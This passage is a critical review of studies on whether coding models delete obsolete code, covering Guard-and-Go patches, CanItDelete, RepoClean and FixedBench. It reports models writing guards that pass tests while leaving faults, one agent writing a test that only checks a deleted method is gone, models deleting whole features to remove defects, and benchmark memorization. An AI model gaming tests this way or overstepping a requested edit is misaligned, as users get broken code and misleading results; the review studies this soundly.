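Every model's median recall on the solved tasks is 100%, so each model deleted every line that the developers deleted on at least half of those tasks. The average is lower because recall is very low on a minority of tasks. On a quarter of the solved tasks, Opus 4.5 deleted no more than 39% of the lines that the developers deleted, and Kimi-K2 no more than 20%.

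Ebrahimi and colleagues also conclude that every model deletes less than the developer, on solved and failed tasks alike. Their averages don't show this for the solved tasks. If recall and precision are equal on a task, the model deleted the same number of lines as the developer. Average recall and precision are almost equal on the solved tasks, so the models may have deleted about as much code as the developers but in partly different places.

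The low recall on failed tasks is weak evidence of any habit, because those tasks may be harder and some are probably flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. In one, the developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task description mentions only one and so gives no reason to make the deletions that fixed the other two.

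### Finding the function but keeping the line

On the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the reference deletions, edited the enclosing function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, and deleted the exact line for 44.6% to 51.6%.

These last percentages are well below the average recall of 65% to 72% because they weight every line equally, while the average weights every task equally. Suppose the developers deleted one line in one task and ten in another, and a model deleted the single line and four of the ten. Its recall is 100% on one task and 40% on the other, averaging 70%, but it deleted only 5 of the 11 lines, or 45%. The gap in the real data means the models reproduced small deletions more fully than large ones.

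Roughly half of the lines that the models left in place were in a function, class or module that they edited. In those cases the model had reached the right area, but it may not have read the relevant code, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge, because a class can be hundreds of lines long and a model can edit one part without looking at the rest.

Memorization could have raised the recall figures. For its audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. One developer patch, for the astronomy library Astropy, only deletes seven lines. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the deleted condition and the comment above it from memory, and named their file and function. Opus 4.5 also has the highest deletion recall of the five models, and its recall on unfamiliar code could well be lower.

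### What the models write instead

Suppose the online shop reads the size of a discount from the last two characters of the customer's discount code:

```python
def discount(code):
    return int(code[-2:])     # "SPRING20" gives 20
```

A customer enters `WELCOME5` and the checkout crashes, because Python can't turn "E5" into a number. The maintainer deletes the line and looks up the code in a table that the shop already keeps:

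```python
def discount(code):
    return DISCOUNTS[code]
```

The commonest kind of Guard-and-Go patch handles the reported case separately and leaves the old code to deal with everything else:

```python
def discount(code):
    if not code[-2].isdigit():
        return int(code[-1])
    return int(code[-2:])
```

Both codes now work. But if the shop later offers 10% off with the code `SUMMER2025`, this function will take off 25%.

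Another kind catches the error and returns a default value:

```python
def discount(code):
    try:
        return int(code[-2:])
    except ValueError:
        return 0
```

The checkout no longer crashes, but the customer with `WELCOME5` pays full price. A test that checks only for the crash would pass.

Ebrahimi and colleagues sorted 550 Guard-and-Go patches into ten forms. The six commonest are:

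| Form | What the patch does | Share of the 550 | Passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained path as live fallback | Handles the reported case and leaves the old code as the default | 40.2% | 68.3% |
| Special-case carve-out | Adds a branch, or relaxes a condition, for one type of input | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| Missing-element check | Returns a default if something the old code needs is absent | 10.9% | 81.7% |
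| Symptom patch | Suppresses the error where it appears, not where it arises | 9.3% | 66.7% |
| Exception capture | Catches the old code's errors and returns a default | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Missing-functionality injection | Adds new logic or settings in place of the developers' restructuring | 6.4% | 74.3% |

The old code still runs in most of these patches. The old branch becomes unreachable in only 10 of the 550, and the `offer_active` switch from the earlier example is closest to those. A model can't improve the discount patch just by deleting the old line, because `SPRING20` would stop working. It would have to replace the whole method of reading discounts from codes with the table. A model that misses this option will write a guard even if it has no learned preference against deleting code.

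### A guard that hides a misunderstanding

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a real guard that passed the benchmark's tests and was wrong. SymPy, a mathematics library, refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. Slightly simplified, the check looked like this:

```python
for a in coords:
    if a.is_number and im(a):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
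```

`im(a)` gives the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real coordinate this is zero, which Python treats as false. But when users switch off SymPy's evaluation of formulas, `im(a)` stays a formula, which Python treats as true, so the check also rejected points with real coordinates.

The developers changed the condition to ask whether the imaginary part is known to differ from zero:

```python
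for a in coords:
    if a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

CodeStory, a coding tool built on language models, put the old check behind a condition:

```python
if evaluate:
    for a in coords:
        if a.is_number and im(a):
            raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

This fixes the reported symptom, since ordinary points now work when evaluation is off. But points with imaginary coordinates are also accepted, because the check no longer runs. Writing the developers' version requires working out why `im(a)` counted as true, while adding the guard requires only noticing that the problem occurs when evaluation is off.

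If models often write guards because they haven't found the underlying fault, guards should fail more often than other repairs. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' data, 72.2% of Guard-and-Go patches passed the tests, compared with 85.2% of patches that removed or replaced most of what the developers had removed. Harder tasks could also explain the difference, by both encouraging guards and causing failures.

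Wang and colleagues also found evidence, not based on line counts, that models tend to add code. They took three coding tools' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and used a language model to write further tests that might distinguish each patch from the developers' own. They found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers'. In a sample of 77 of these, 21 differed because the model's patch had something extra, and only 4 because it lacked something. Thirteen of the 21 explicitly handled additional situations, such as special inputs.

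Extra behavior isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues judged 22 of the 77 patches definitely incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The CodeStory patch was wrong because it accepted input the program was supposed to reject, whereas a patch that adds a check for empty input might be an improvement.

### How solid the 29% figure is

According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%) are Guard-and-Go. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, assigned the labels based on each bug report, both patches and some precomputed facts about the deletions. It chose from three labels: Guard-and-Go, *Delete-and-Replace* for patches that remove or replace most of the code the developers removed, and *non-reference alternative* for repairs made elsewhere. It had to cite lines from the patches as evidence, and the researchers rejected any label whose cited lines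 didn't exist.

This rule catches invented evidence but not a wrong interpretation of real lines. The reported human check covers only the ten forms. One author looked at 50 patches, five of each form, and confirmed that the cited lines fitted the definition. This supports the descriptions of the forms but does not estimate how often the classifier confused Guard-and-Go with the other two labels.

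The published counts are another reason to treat the 29% figure for Guard-and-Go with caution. The classifier labeled 2,358 patches, but the 377 tasks with reference deletions can supply at most 1,885 patches from five models. At least 473 of the labeled patches must belong to tasks where, by the study's definition, the developers deleted nothing, and it's unclear what Guard-and-Go could mean there. If the classifier never used that label on those tasks, guards make up more than 29% of the patches for tasks with deletions. If it did, some of the labels are wrong.

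The classifier labeled 684 patches Guard-and-Go, but 134 of them fit none of the ten forms. By subtraction, 124 of those 134 (93%) passed the tests, compared with 67% of the patches that had a form. This large difference suggests that some of the 134 aren't guards. Counting only patches with an identified form lowers the Guard-and-Go share from 29% to about 22%, which would still make the pattern common.

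Passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developers' patches in 61% of cases, counting both added and deleted lines. The share was 98% for GLM-4.6 but 33% for Opus 4.5, whose Guard-and-Go patches were more often smaller than larger. Some of the extra lines may come from scripts that models wrote to reproduce the bug and left behind. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) removes newly added files before comparing patch sizes for this reason, but Ebrahimi and colleagues don't mention doing so for their size comparison.

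Opus 4.5's small guards could also come from a preference for small changes. A two-line condition makes a shorter patch than removing a twenty-line block, so a model trained to keep its changes small could leave old code in place without any particular preference for adding code.

### Tests that fail if the old code remains

For the second experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new patches with four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They started from the 69 tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the developer patch. In each task they grouped the deleted lines into units, such as a complete `if` block, and scored each unit. Removed conditions and control flow scored highly, while a removed import on its own lost points. The highest-scoring unit became the target.

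This gave targets for 63 tasks. The researchers set aside 24 of them because the benchmark's tests already covered the target. For 34 of the other 39, they could write a check that fails on the original code and passes on the developers' version. Each check reads the source file as text, without running the program, and fails if the target lines are still in the relevant place.

| Model | Passed the original tests, of 34 | Also removed the target |
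| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 26 (76.5%) | 18 (52.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 (61.8%) | 15 (44.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 (61.8%) | 14 (41.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 (52.9%) | 10 (29.4%) |
| All four | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

On tasks where removal was a large part of the developers' repair, these models made the main deletion in 57 of their 86 passing patches (two-thirds), even though neither the bug reports nor the original tests required it. The other 29 patches still contained the target. This rules out a complete inability to delete code unasked, and it means that any preference against deletion is fairly weak, at least where the bug report gives some reason to change the code in question.

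*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* attributes the drop in its abstract to original tests that rarely check removal. But the study's selection process found that existing tests covered the target in 24 of 63 tasks (38%), which contradicts "rarely". The study excluded those 24 tasks, which makes sense for finding gaps in the tests but raises the share of passing patches that keep the target. If the models had passed the excluded tasks at the same rate as the others and always removed the target, the share across all 63 tasks would have been about 20% instead of 34%.

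Comparing text can also wrongly accept or reject a patch. In the discount example, a check for the line `return int(code[-2:])` would reject the patch with the fallback, as intended. But it would accept a patch with `return int(code[len(code) - 2:])`, which does the same thing. It would also reject a patch that used the table for new codes but kept the old line for printed vouchers missing from the table, which might be what the shop needs.

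Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that they judged the same patches by both standards, so the drop can't come from random variation between runs. This answers one objection well, but it doesn't show that a correct repair has to remove the target. They accept this, and describe the result as a gap in evaluation that doesn't isolate why models leave the code in place. Partly for this reason, they built CanItDelete, where the only request is for deletion.

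### What would a second developer have deleted?

Like CodeTaste, both experiments use the developers' change as the standard and have no second human version to compare it with. Nobody has measured a second developer's deletion recall against the first on SWE-bench Verified. If it were also about 70%, the models' averages on solved tasks would be unremarkable, whereas 95% would point to a real difference between models and people.

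Ebrahimi and colleagues reply that they look for patterns that recur across models and tasks. Recurrence makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one model, but a bug report that suggests a different fix from the one the developers chose would affect all five models in the same way. Developers also sometimes tidy nearby code while fixing a bug, and those deletions lower the recall of any model that does only what the report describes.

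The Guard-and-Go labels are more informative here than recall because they describe what the models did with the old code. A model that fixed the bug somewhere else should get the non-reference label. But a guard can be a legitimate alternative to the reference fix, so the count of guards needs a human baseline. The same classifier could label a second human-written patch for each bug. A difference between models and humans in the share of guards would be much better evidence of a habit specific to models.

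### What maintainers accept

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has compared model patches with human ones using maintainers' judgment instead of line counts. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 of the original developer patches. They didn't know which patches came from models. They didn't have the projects' automated tests, but they knew that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

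The maintainers accepted 68% of the developer patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model patches that pass the tests. The 68% rate also shows how much competent reviewers can disagree about a repair, which is a reason not to treat any single developer patch as the ideal.

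The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the bug, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. "Poor quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. METR didn't count how many patches were rejected for leaving old code in place. The study therefore confirms that passing tests is a much lower standard than acceptance, but it doesn't show that Guard-and-Go is a main cause of the difference.

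METR explicitly doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the quality problems. This prediction favors the view that models have unused ability, but METR didn't test other prompts.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also overstate another study's results when they write that reviewers "routinely delete generated methods" from models' proposed changes. That study, *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), tracked 12,343 Python methods that coding agents had added in proposed changes that maintainers later accepted. Only 2.6% of the methods disappeared during review, or 9.9% of those in proposals that were revised at all. These were also new methods, not old code that the model should have removed.

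A smaller result in the same study is more relevant to whether models recognize unnecessary code. Watanabe and colleagues gave GPT-4o the source of each method and asked whether it would survive review. The model identified only 2.6% of the methods that reviewers later deleted, and it praised one deleted method for its readability and clear names. But GPT-4o saw only the method itself, and even a programmer would need to see the rest of the project to judge whether the method was necessary. The result shows that tidy code can mislead a model about whether the code is needed, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with the whole project available.

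### What tests for editing leave unchecked

Leftover code can also go unnoticed in benchmarks where the user directly requests an edit. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) searched more than 150 programming benchmarks for ones that test edits to existing code using human-written instructions, and found two. CanItEdit has 105 hand-written Python problems, and EDIT-Bench has 108 problems collected from programmers' everyday work in a code editor.

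Neither benchmark includes tasks labeled as routine maintenance, and at least 79% of the problems in each are feature requests or bug fixes. A model could therefore score well on both while rarely having to remove anything obsolete.

The tests also differ in how much of the code they run. CanItEdit has a median of 13 tests per problem, which typically run every line of the reference solution. EDIT-Bench has a median of 4, which typically run only 40% of the file. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that 56% of EDIT-Bench's tests check only the edited code. For the 39 problems whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines, they estimated that 59% of the test suites would miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the file. A language model judged the tests' scope, so these two percentages are approximate.

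One EDIT-Bench problem involves adding *dropout*, a technique that randomly disables parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout components in the finished network. A model could add the right number, change the size of other components by mistake, and still pass. Tests like this check for the requested addition, but not whether the rest of the code still works. They would be just as likely to miss an obsolete function left elsewhere in the file as a useful function deleted by mistake.

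Models sometimes delete useful code by mistake. In another EDIT-Bench problem, the user asks for a new method called `save_table` in a program that already has one called `print_table`. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the answers of 12 leading models and found that 5 had removed `print_table`, although the request didn't call for it. They attribute this to a bias toward modifying existing code instead of preserving it. One problem can't establish a general bias, especially when it comes from a set that no model had solved, but these deletions are hard to reconcile with a universal reluctance to delete. The models may have misunderstood what the user wanted to keep and treated the new method as a replacement for the old one.

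## Deletion as the whole task: CanItDelete

When a model fixes a bug, it may leave old code in place for several reasons. Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete to rule out most of them. Each of its 200 tasks has a file and a short request to remove something from it, and the correct edit adds nothing. The model doesn't have to search a repository or write replacement code.

Even so, the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on only 79.0% of the tasks, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, on 18.0%.

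### Finding 200 hard deletions

Ebrahimi and colleagues searched the histories of 200 popular projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript, for commits that had deleted lines from a file without adding any to it. They found 79,074 such edits, or 74,485 without duplicates. They ranked these by the length of the file ($L$), the number of lines deleted ($C$) and the number of separate places where the deletions occur ($H$). Each measure becomes a percentile $p$, the share of candidates that score no higher, and the difficulty index is the average of the three:

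$$d=\frac{p_L+p_C+p_H}{3}$$

An edit at the 99th percentile for length, the 98th for deleted lines and the 97th for separate places would score 0.98. The benchmark consists of the 200 highest-scoring edits, with at most one file from each commit.

In a typical task, the model gets an eight-word request and has to remove 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests from the original file and the developers' edit. A language model and one of the researchers then checked that each request covered every deletion and that a reader could find all the places from the file alone. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the tested models, which may give it a small advantage.

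The researchers picked the hardest edits, so Opus 4.8's score of 79.0% is a poor guide to how often it would succeed at everyday cleanup. The scoring is also all-or-nothing. If a task required edits in four places and success at each were independent, a 79% success rate would mean getting each place right about 94% of the time, and Qwen3-30B's 18% would mean about 65%. Memorization, however, could inflate the scores, since the projects are some of the best-known on GitHub.

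### What counts as a clean deletion

Suppose the request is to remove the spring offer from this file:

```python
OFFER_TEXT = "Free delivery over 50"

def amount_due(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return total
    return total + 4

def refund_due(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return total
    return total + 4
```

The model should delete the first line and both `if` blocks. A program, not a language model, scores the answer by comparing it with the original file and the developers' version. It accepts the answer if all the target code is gone, the remaining code has the same structure as the developers' version, and the model made no unrelated code changes. The program ignores differences in spacing and ordinary explanatory comments.

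Because the two `if` blocks are identical, a simple text comparison could score a deletion incorrectly. The scoring program therefore tracks each line by its position and surroundings, so a model that removes the block from `amount_due` gets no credit for the copy in `refund_due`.

A model might also comment the code out:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    # if total >= 50:
    #     return total
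    return total + 4
```

Python ignores everything after a `#`, so this function behaves as if the two lines were gone, and a test that runs it can't detect them. But the user asked the model to remove the offer, and the next programmer still has to read the old lines and work out whether anybody needs them. CanItDelete counts commented-out code as a failure. It also rejects code hidden in a branch that never runs, such as `if False:`, or behind an early `return`.

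Requiring a match with the developers' version can also penalize good edits. Suppose that deleting the offer leaves an import unused, and the developers overlooked it. A model that removes the import fails because it deleted more than the developers did. On SWE Atlas, by contrast, a patch can fail for leaving an unused import in place.

### Leaving too much and removing too much

Ebrahimi and colleagues divide failures by whether any of the target code remains. In an incomplete deletion, the model may remove only part of the target, or it may *add and retain*, writing new code while leaving the target in place. If the target is gone but the edit is still invalid, the usual reason is over-deletion. The table shows the three most common types as shares of each model's failures.

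| Model | Success | Add and retain | Partial removal | Over-deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 12% | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 21% | 6% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 18% | 13% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% | 16% | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 35% | 23% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.5% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
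| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46% | 28% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 32% | 26% | 9% |

Incomplete deletions of all types make up 69.8% of the failures, and they are the majority for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2.

In Ebrahimi and colleagues' results, add-and-retain, partial removal and over-deletion each account for roughly a quarter of the failures across all twelve models. Add-and-retain is the most common type only for GPT-5 and the two Qwen models. These percentages don't support their claim that add-and-retain, which they equate with Guard-and-Go, is the dominant failure.

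Add-and-retain is the type that most suggests a preference for adding. Opus 4.8 did it on only about 5 of the 200 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 11, while the Qwen models did it on about a quarter of all tasks.

From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while invalid edits after full removal rose from 14 to 32. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as one fault replacing another. But the number of tasks on which the model removed the whole target also rose, from 86 to 180, so the share of those tasks with invalid edits only went from 16% to 18%.

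The newer model is therefore not noticeably more likely to delete too much once it has removed the target. It removes the target much more often, which gives it more chances to delete too much. It may even be somewhat better at deleting only what it should, since the 180 tasks probably include many that were too hard for GPT-4.1.

### Four prompts with increasing help

Five of the models also answered three longer versions of each request. The second prompt requires complete removal and forbids guards, comments, disabled branches, fallbacks and other workarounds. The third also names the functions or regions that contain the target. The fourth adds the exact lines to delete and an instruction to preserve all other text. The table gives the success rates.

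| Model | Short request | Workarounds forbidden | Region named | Exact lines given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (173 tasks) | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

Opus 4.8 has fewer tasks because technical failures at the provider left some prompts without a usable response.

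Prompting the models not to use workarounds changed success by between −2.5 and +2.5 points. If the models chose additions because they misunderstood the intent, this prompt should have helped. But a small gain doesn't always mean that the problem is rare, as the background section showed.

For Opus 4.8, it probably does. If the model had been failing to choose deletion on one task in ten, and the second prompt had completely fixed this, its success rate would have risen by about 8 points to reach 79.8%. The actual gain was 1.2 points. Qwen3-235B fails so often for other reasons that the same fix would have added less than 3 points, and it gained 2.5. Its result is therefore consistent with the prompt removing a fairly common tendency to avoid deletion, and equally with the prompt having no effect.

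Success was 0 to 7 points higher when the request named the region than with the short request, and GLM-5.2 gained the most. Finding the right part of the file was therefore a minor problem for most models, which is expected when the whole file is in the prompt.

Success was 6.5 to 31.5 points higher when the prompt gave the exact lines than with the short request. This gain probably comes mostly from the added information rather than from more forceful wording, which the background section raised as a possible explanation. The second prompt was already very forceful and achieved almost nothing.

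However, the exact-lines prompt supplies more than the edges of the deletion. It also identifies which lines belong to the feature and resolves any ambiguity in the short request. A model given only a named region, which can be hundreds of lines long, would still have to work out which of its lines belong to the feature.

Switching from the short request to exact lines affected the two kinds of failure differently. The next table shows each kind as a share of all attempts under both conditions.

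| Model | Incomplete deletions | Invalid edits after full removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% → 0.6% | 6.9% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% → 3.0% | 16.0% → 16.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% → 3.0% | 15.0% → 12.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.0% → 3.0% | 18.5% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% → 17.5% | 20.5% → 26.0% |

When the prompt lists every line to delete, incomplete deletion nearly disappears for four of the five models. This fits the idea that a model leaves code in place when it is unclear which lines belong to the target. The exception is Qwen3-235B, which still left target code behind on 35 tasks.

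GPT-5.6 Sol made 32, 35, 33 and 33 invalid edits under the four prompts. No hint reduced the failures, which is the result predicted in the background section for a model that can't carry out the edit cleanly.

Copying errors could explain some of these failures. In training examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues built in a similar way, the model returns the whole edited file. If the benchmark also requires this, a model could drop or change a line while reproducing 1,500 others. That would still be a failure of execution, but it would have little to do with deleting code, and a model with an ordinary editing tool wouldn't make that mistake.

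### "Control" or capability?

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that current models "lack control rather than capability". This is right in the narrow sense that most of the models tested can delete code that someone has marked. When the prompt included the exact lines, four of the five removed all of the target on at least 97% of tasks.

But working out where a deletion ends is also a skill. The short request is clear about what should go, and the researchers checked that the file contains enough information to find every piece. A model that removes three of the four pieces is evidently trying to do what the user asked, so by Harding and Sharadin's test its failure is evidence about ability. The paper's summary of the four prompts also describes exact localization and staying within scope as "distinct capabilities". Calling the problem "control" suggests a bad habit in a model that can already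 identify what to delete, which these results don't show.

These results don't prove a fixed lack of skill either. CanItDelete seems to collect one answer per prompt, and the models in SWE-Refactor did far better when they could see error messages. A model that could search the file for every remaining mention of the offer would probably find many of the pieces it missed.

Some of the boundaries may also be debatable. There were 19 tasks that none of the twelve models solved with the short request, and Ebrahimi and colleagues again report no scores for human programmers.

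Other evidence suggests that excess editing is partly a default that a prompt can change. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small bugs into 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest correct repair for each. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no more change than the smallest repair. The share of functions that passed their tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points. A one-clause instruction shouldn't have reduced the excess by a third if the models lacked the skill to make small repairs.

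Those functions average only 10 lines, so the result may not apply to long files. In CanItDelete, telling GPT-5.6 Sol to preserve all unmarked text didn't reduce its invalid edits.

Recognizing unnecessary code seems to be a harder problem to fix. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, asked 17 models to justify every block of their own successful patches and drop any they couldn't justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed.

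The task directly asked the models to cut unnecessary code, but they missed most of it. A bias toward keeping their own code could have contributed, but it wouldn't explain why they also removed blocks that were needed. Goel and colleagues classify a block as unneeded mainly by removing it and rerunning the tests. Most of the unneeded blocks did change the program's behavior in some way, so even a careful reviewer might have kept many of them.

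### Deletion with and without a request

All four CanItDelete prompts, even the shortest, ask for deletion. Comparing them can therefore show what helps a model delete code when asked, but not whether it would choose to delete code without being asked. Ebrahimi and colleagues' only evidence on that question comes from their bug-report experiments.

Four models appear in both CanItDelete and the experiment that added deletion checks to bug reports. The first column below gives the share of each model's test-passing repairs that also removed the main target. The second gives the share of CanItDelete tasks in which the model removed the whole target, even if the rest of the edit was invalid.

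| Model | Removed the target unasked | Removed the target on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 21 (71%) | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 of 26 (69%) | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 of 18 (56%) | 73.5% |

All four models removed the target more often when asked, by 16 to 20 points. It would be tempting to treat this gap as the size of their preference against deleting, but the two sets of results differ in almost everything else:

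| | Bug reports | CanItDelete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Repairs in which deletion made up at least a quarter of the developers' changes | The 200 hardest deletion-only edits |
| Context | A whole repository | One complete file |
| Target | One block of code | About 34 lines in four places |
| Other work | Diagnosing the bug and often writing new code | None |
| Scoring | The tests pass and the target text is gone | The target is gone and the rest matches the developers' version |

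These differences affect the gap in opposite directions. Removing one block is easier than removing code from four places, so the gap might be wider if the targets were equally difficult. But excluding tasks whose tests already covered the target lowers the figures for unasked deletion even if models aren't reluctant to delete, as do any valid repairs that keep the target. Each model also has only 18 to 26 repairs, so one patch changes its result by 4 to 6 points.

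A proper comparison would give the same model the same repository and tools, change only the request, and score every answer the same way. One prompt would describe a problem that deletion solves, another would also state that certain code is obsolete, and a third would ask for that code to be removed. The change in score between the first and second prompts would show how much depends on recognizing obsolete code, and the change between the second and third would show how much depends on choosing to delete it. The comparison would need several runs per task, because a model may choose differently each time, and some tasks where code that looks obsolete should stay. Programmers working from the same prompts would provide a human baseline.

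### The same cleanup with two instructions

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to this design in *RepoClean*, as CodeTaste did for refactoring. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into the current versions, and kept the cases where it made at least one passing test file fail. An agent can then repair the project by deletion alone. The old code averages 257 lines in about 16 files, so the tasks are far more spread out than those in CanItDelete.

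Yuan and colleagues tested three models on 40 of the tasks, once with an instruction to clean up old code and once without. The starting code, tools and time limit stayed the same. *Deletion coverage*, the share of reinserted lines that the agent deletes, was 69.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 69.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 50.0% for Qwen3.8-27B when the prompt asked for cleanup. Without that request, it fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points.

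The tasks were identical, so a lack of skill at making the deletions can't explain the fall. The models could delete substantially more of this code than they did by default.

This still doesn't measure preference alone. An agent given the cleanup instruction learns that the repository contains obsolete code, which it would otherwise have to discover. Coverage also counts every reinserted line, including lines that don't make any test fail. An agent that gets the project working again and leaves harmless old code alone has arguably done what the user asked.

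The task was still hard when models were asked to clean up. With that request, GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, deleted 76.2% of the old lines on the full set of 200 tasks but got every test file to pass on only 23.0% of the tasks. Only 2.1% of the failed runs had deleted nothing, so an outright refusal to delete was rarely the problem.

The mistakes included deleting too little and deleting too much. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method and wrote a new one to support it. Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed.

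Telling models in the prompt which files contained old code didn't reliably fix this. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15.0% to 27.5%, or five more tasks out of 40. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash deleted more of the old lines but completed one task fewer. As in CanItDelete, finding the right area helped some models, but they still had to determine which code in it was obsolete.

### Models that delete too much unasked

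Models sometimes delete useful code that nobody mentioned, which they shouldn't do if they simply disliked deleting. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make 212 small changes to C projects. One task was to add support for an escaped backslash to the project packcc. GPT-4o deleted three unrelated branches that handled other special characters, and the project's tests failed.

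Removing unrelated code was uncommon. It was the main fault in 9 of GPT-4o's patches, 6 of Ministral3's and 5 of Qwen3-Coder's. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because Chong and colleagues put each patch in only one category. In another task, GPT-4o removed three variables unrelated to the bug, but the patch also used a variable that didn't exist, so it wouldn't compile. Two of the models are small and the third dates from 2024, so these counts are weak evidence about current models.

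In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), newer models deleted much more. Wynter planted defects in 25 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes awaiting review, and ran three Anthropic models five times on each. The prompt asked them to review the change, fix any problems it introduced and keep the edit minimal. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 eliminated the defect by deleting the new feature in 13 of 125 runs, the medium-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 31, and the large Claude Fable 5.1 in 44. Fable 5.1 also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with no defect.

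Wynter then gave the agents findings from an automatic checker that located each defect. In one version, the checker also reported when an agent had removed a file belonging to the new feature. The three models removed the feature in 19, 29 and 17 runs without that report, and in 7, 2 and 0 runs with it.

The models could often repair the code they would otherwise have deleted. With the deletion report, the share of runs in which the repair compiled and kept the feature rose from 54% to 69% for Haiku 4.5 and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.1 rose from 85% to 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about how well it performs, but less reason to doubt that the models often delete code without it.

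These deletions differ from the ones that models avoid when fixing reported bugs, because the code was new and the rest of the project seldom depended on it. Removing the new file was an easy way to get rid of the defect, whereas the easy way to get rid of a symptom in old code is often to add a condition. A model that satisfies the literal request in the easiest way would do both, without any general preference for adding over deleting.

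## When no change is needed: FixedBench and the bias toward addition

A model that adds a guard to one program and deletes a working feature from another may simply be inclined to change something whenever it gets a request. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested for this with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the correct patch is empty. They took bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix for each one, and then gave the report to a coding agent.

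Suppose someone reports that the online shop still sends out large orders without the delivery fee, but the maintainer deleted the spring offer last week:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    return total + 4
```

An agent should check the function, reply that the problem is gone and leave the code alone. It might instead store the 4 in a variable called `fee`, which doesn't affect what the code does, or change how the shop calculates refunds. FixedBench counts both as failures. It ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation, so an agent can add a test to confirm that the bug is gone without failing.

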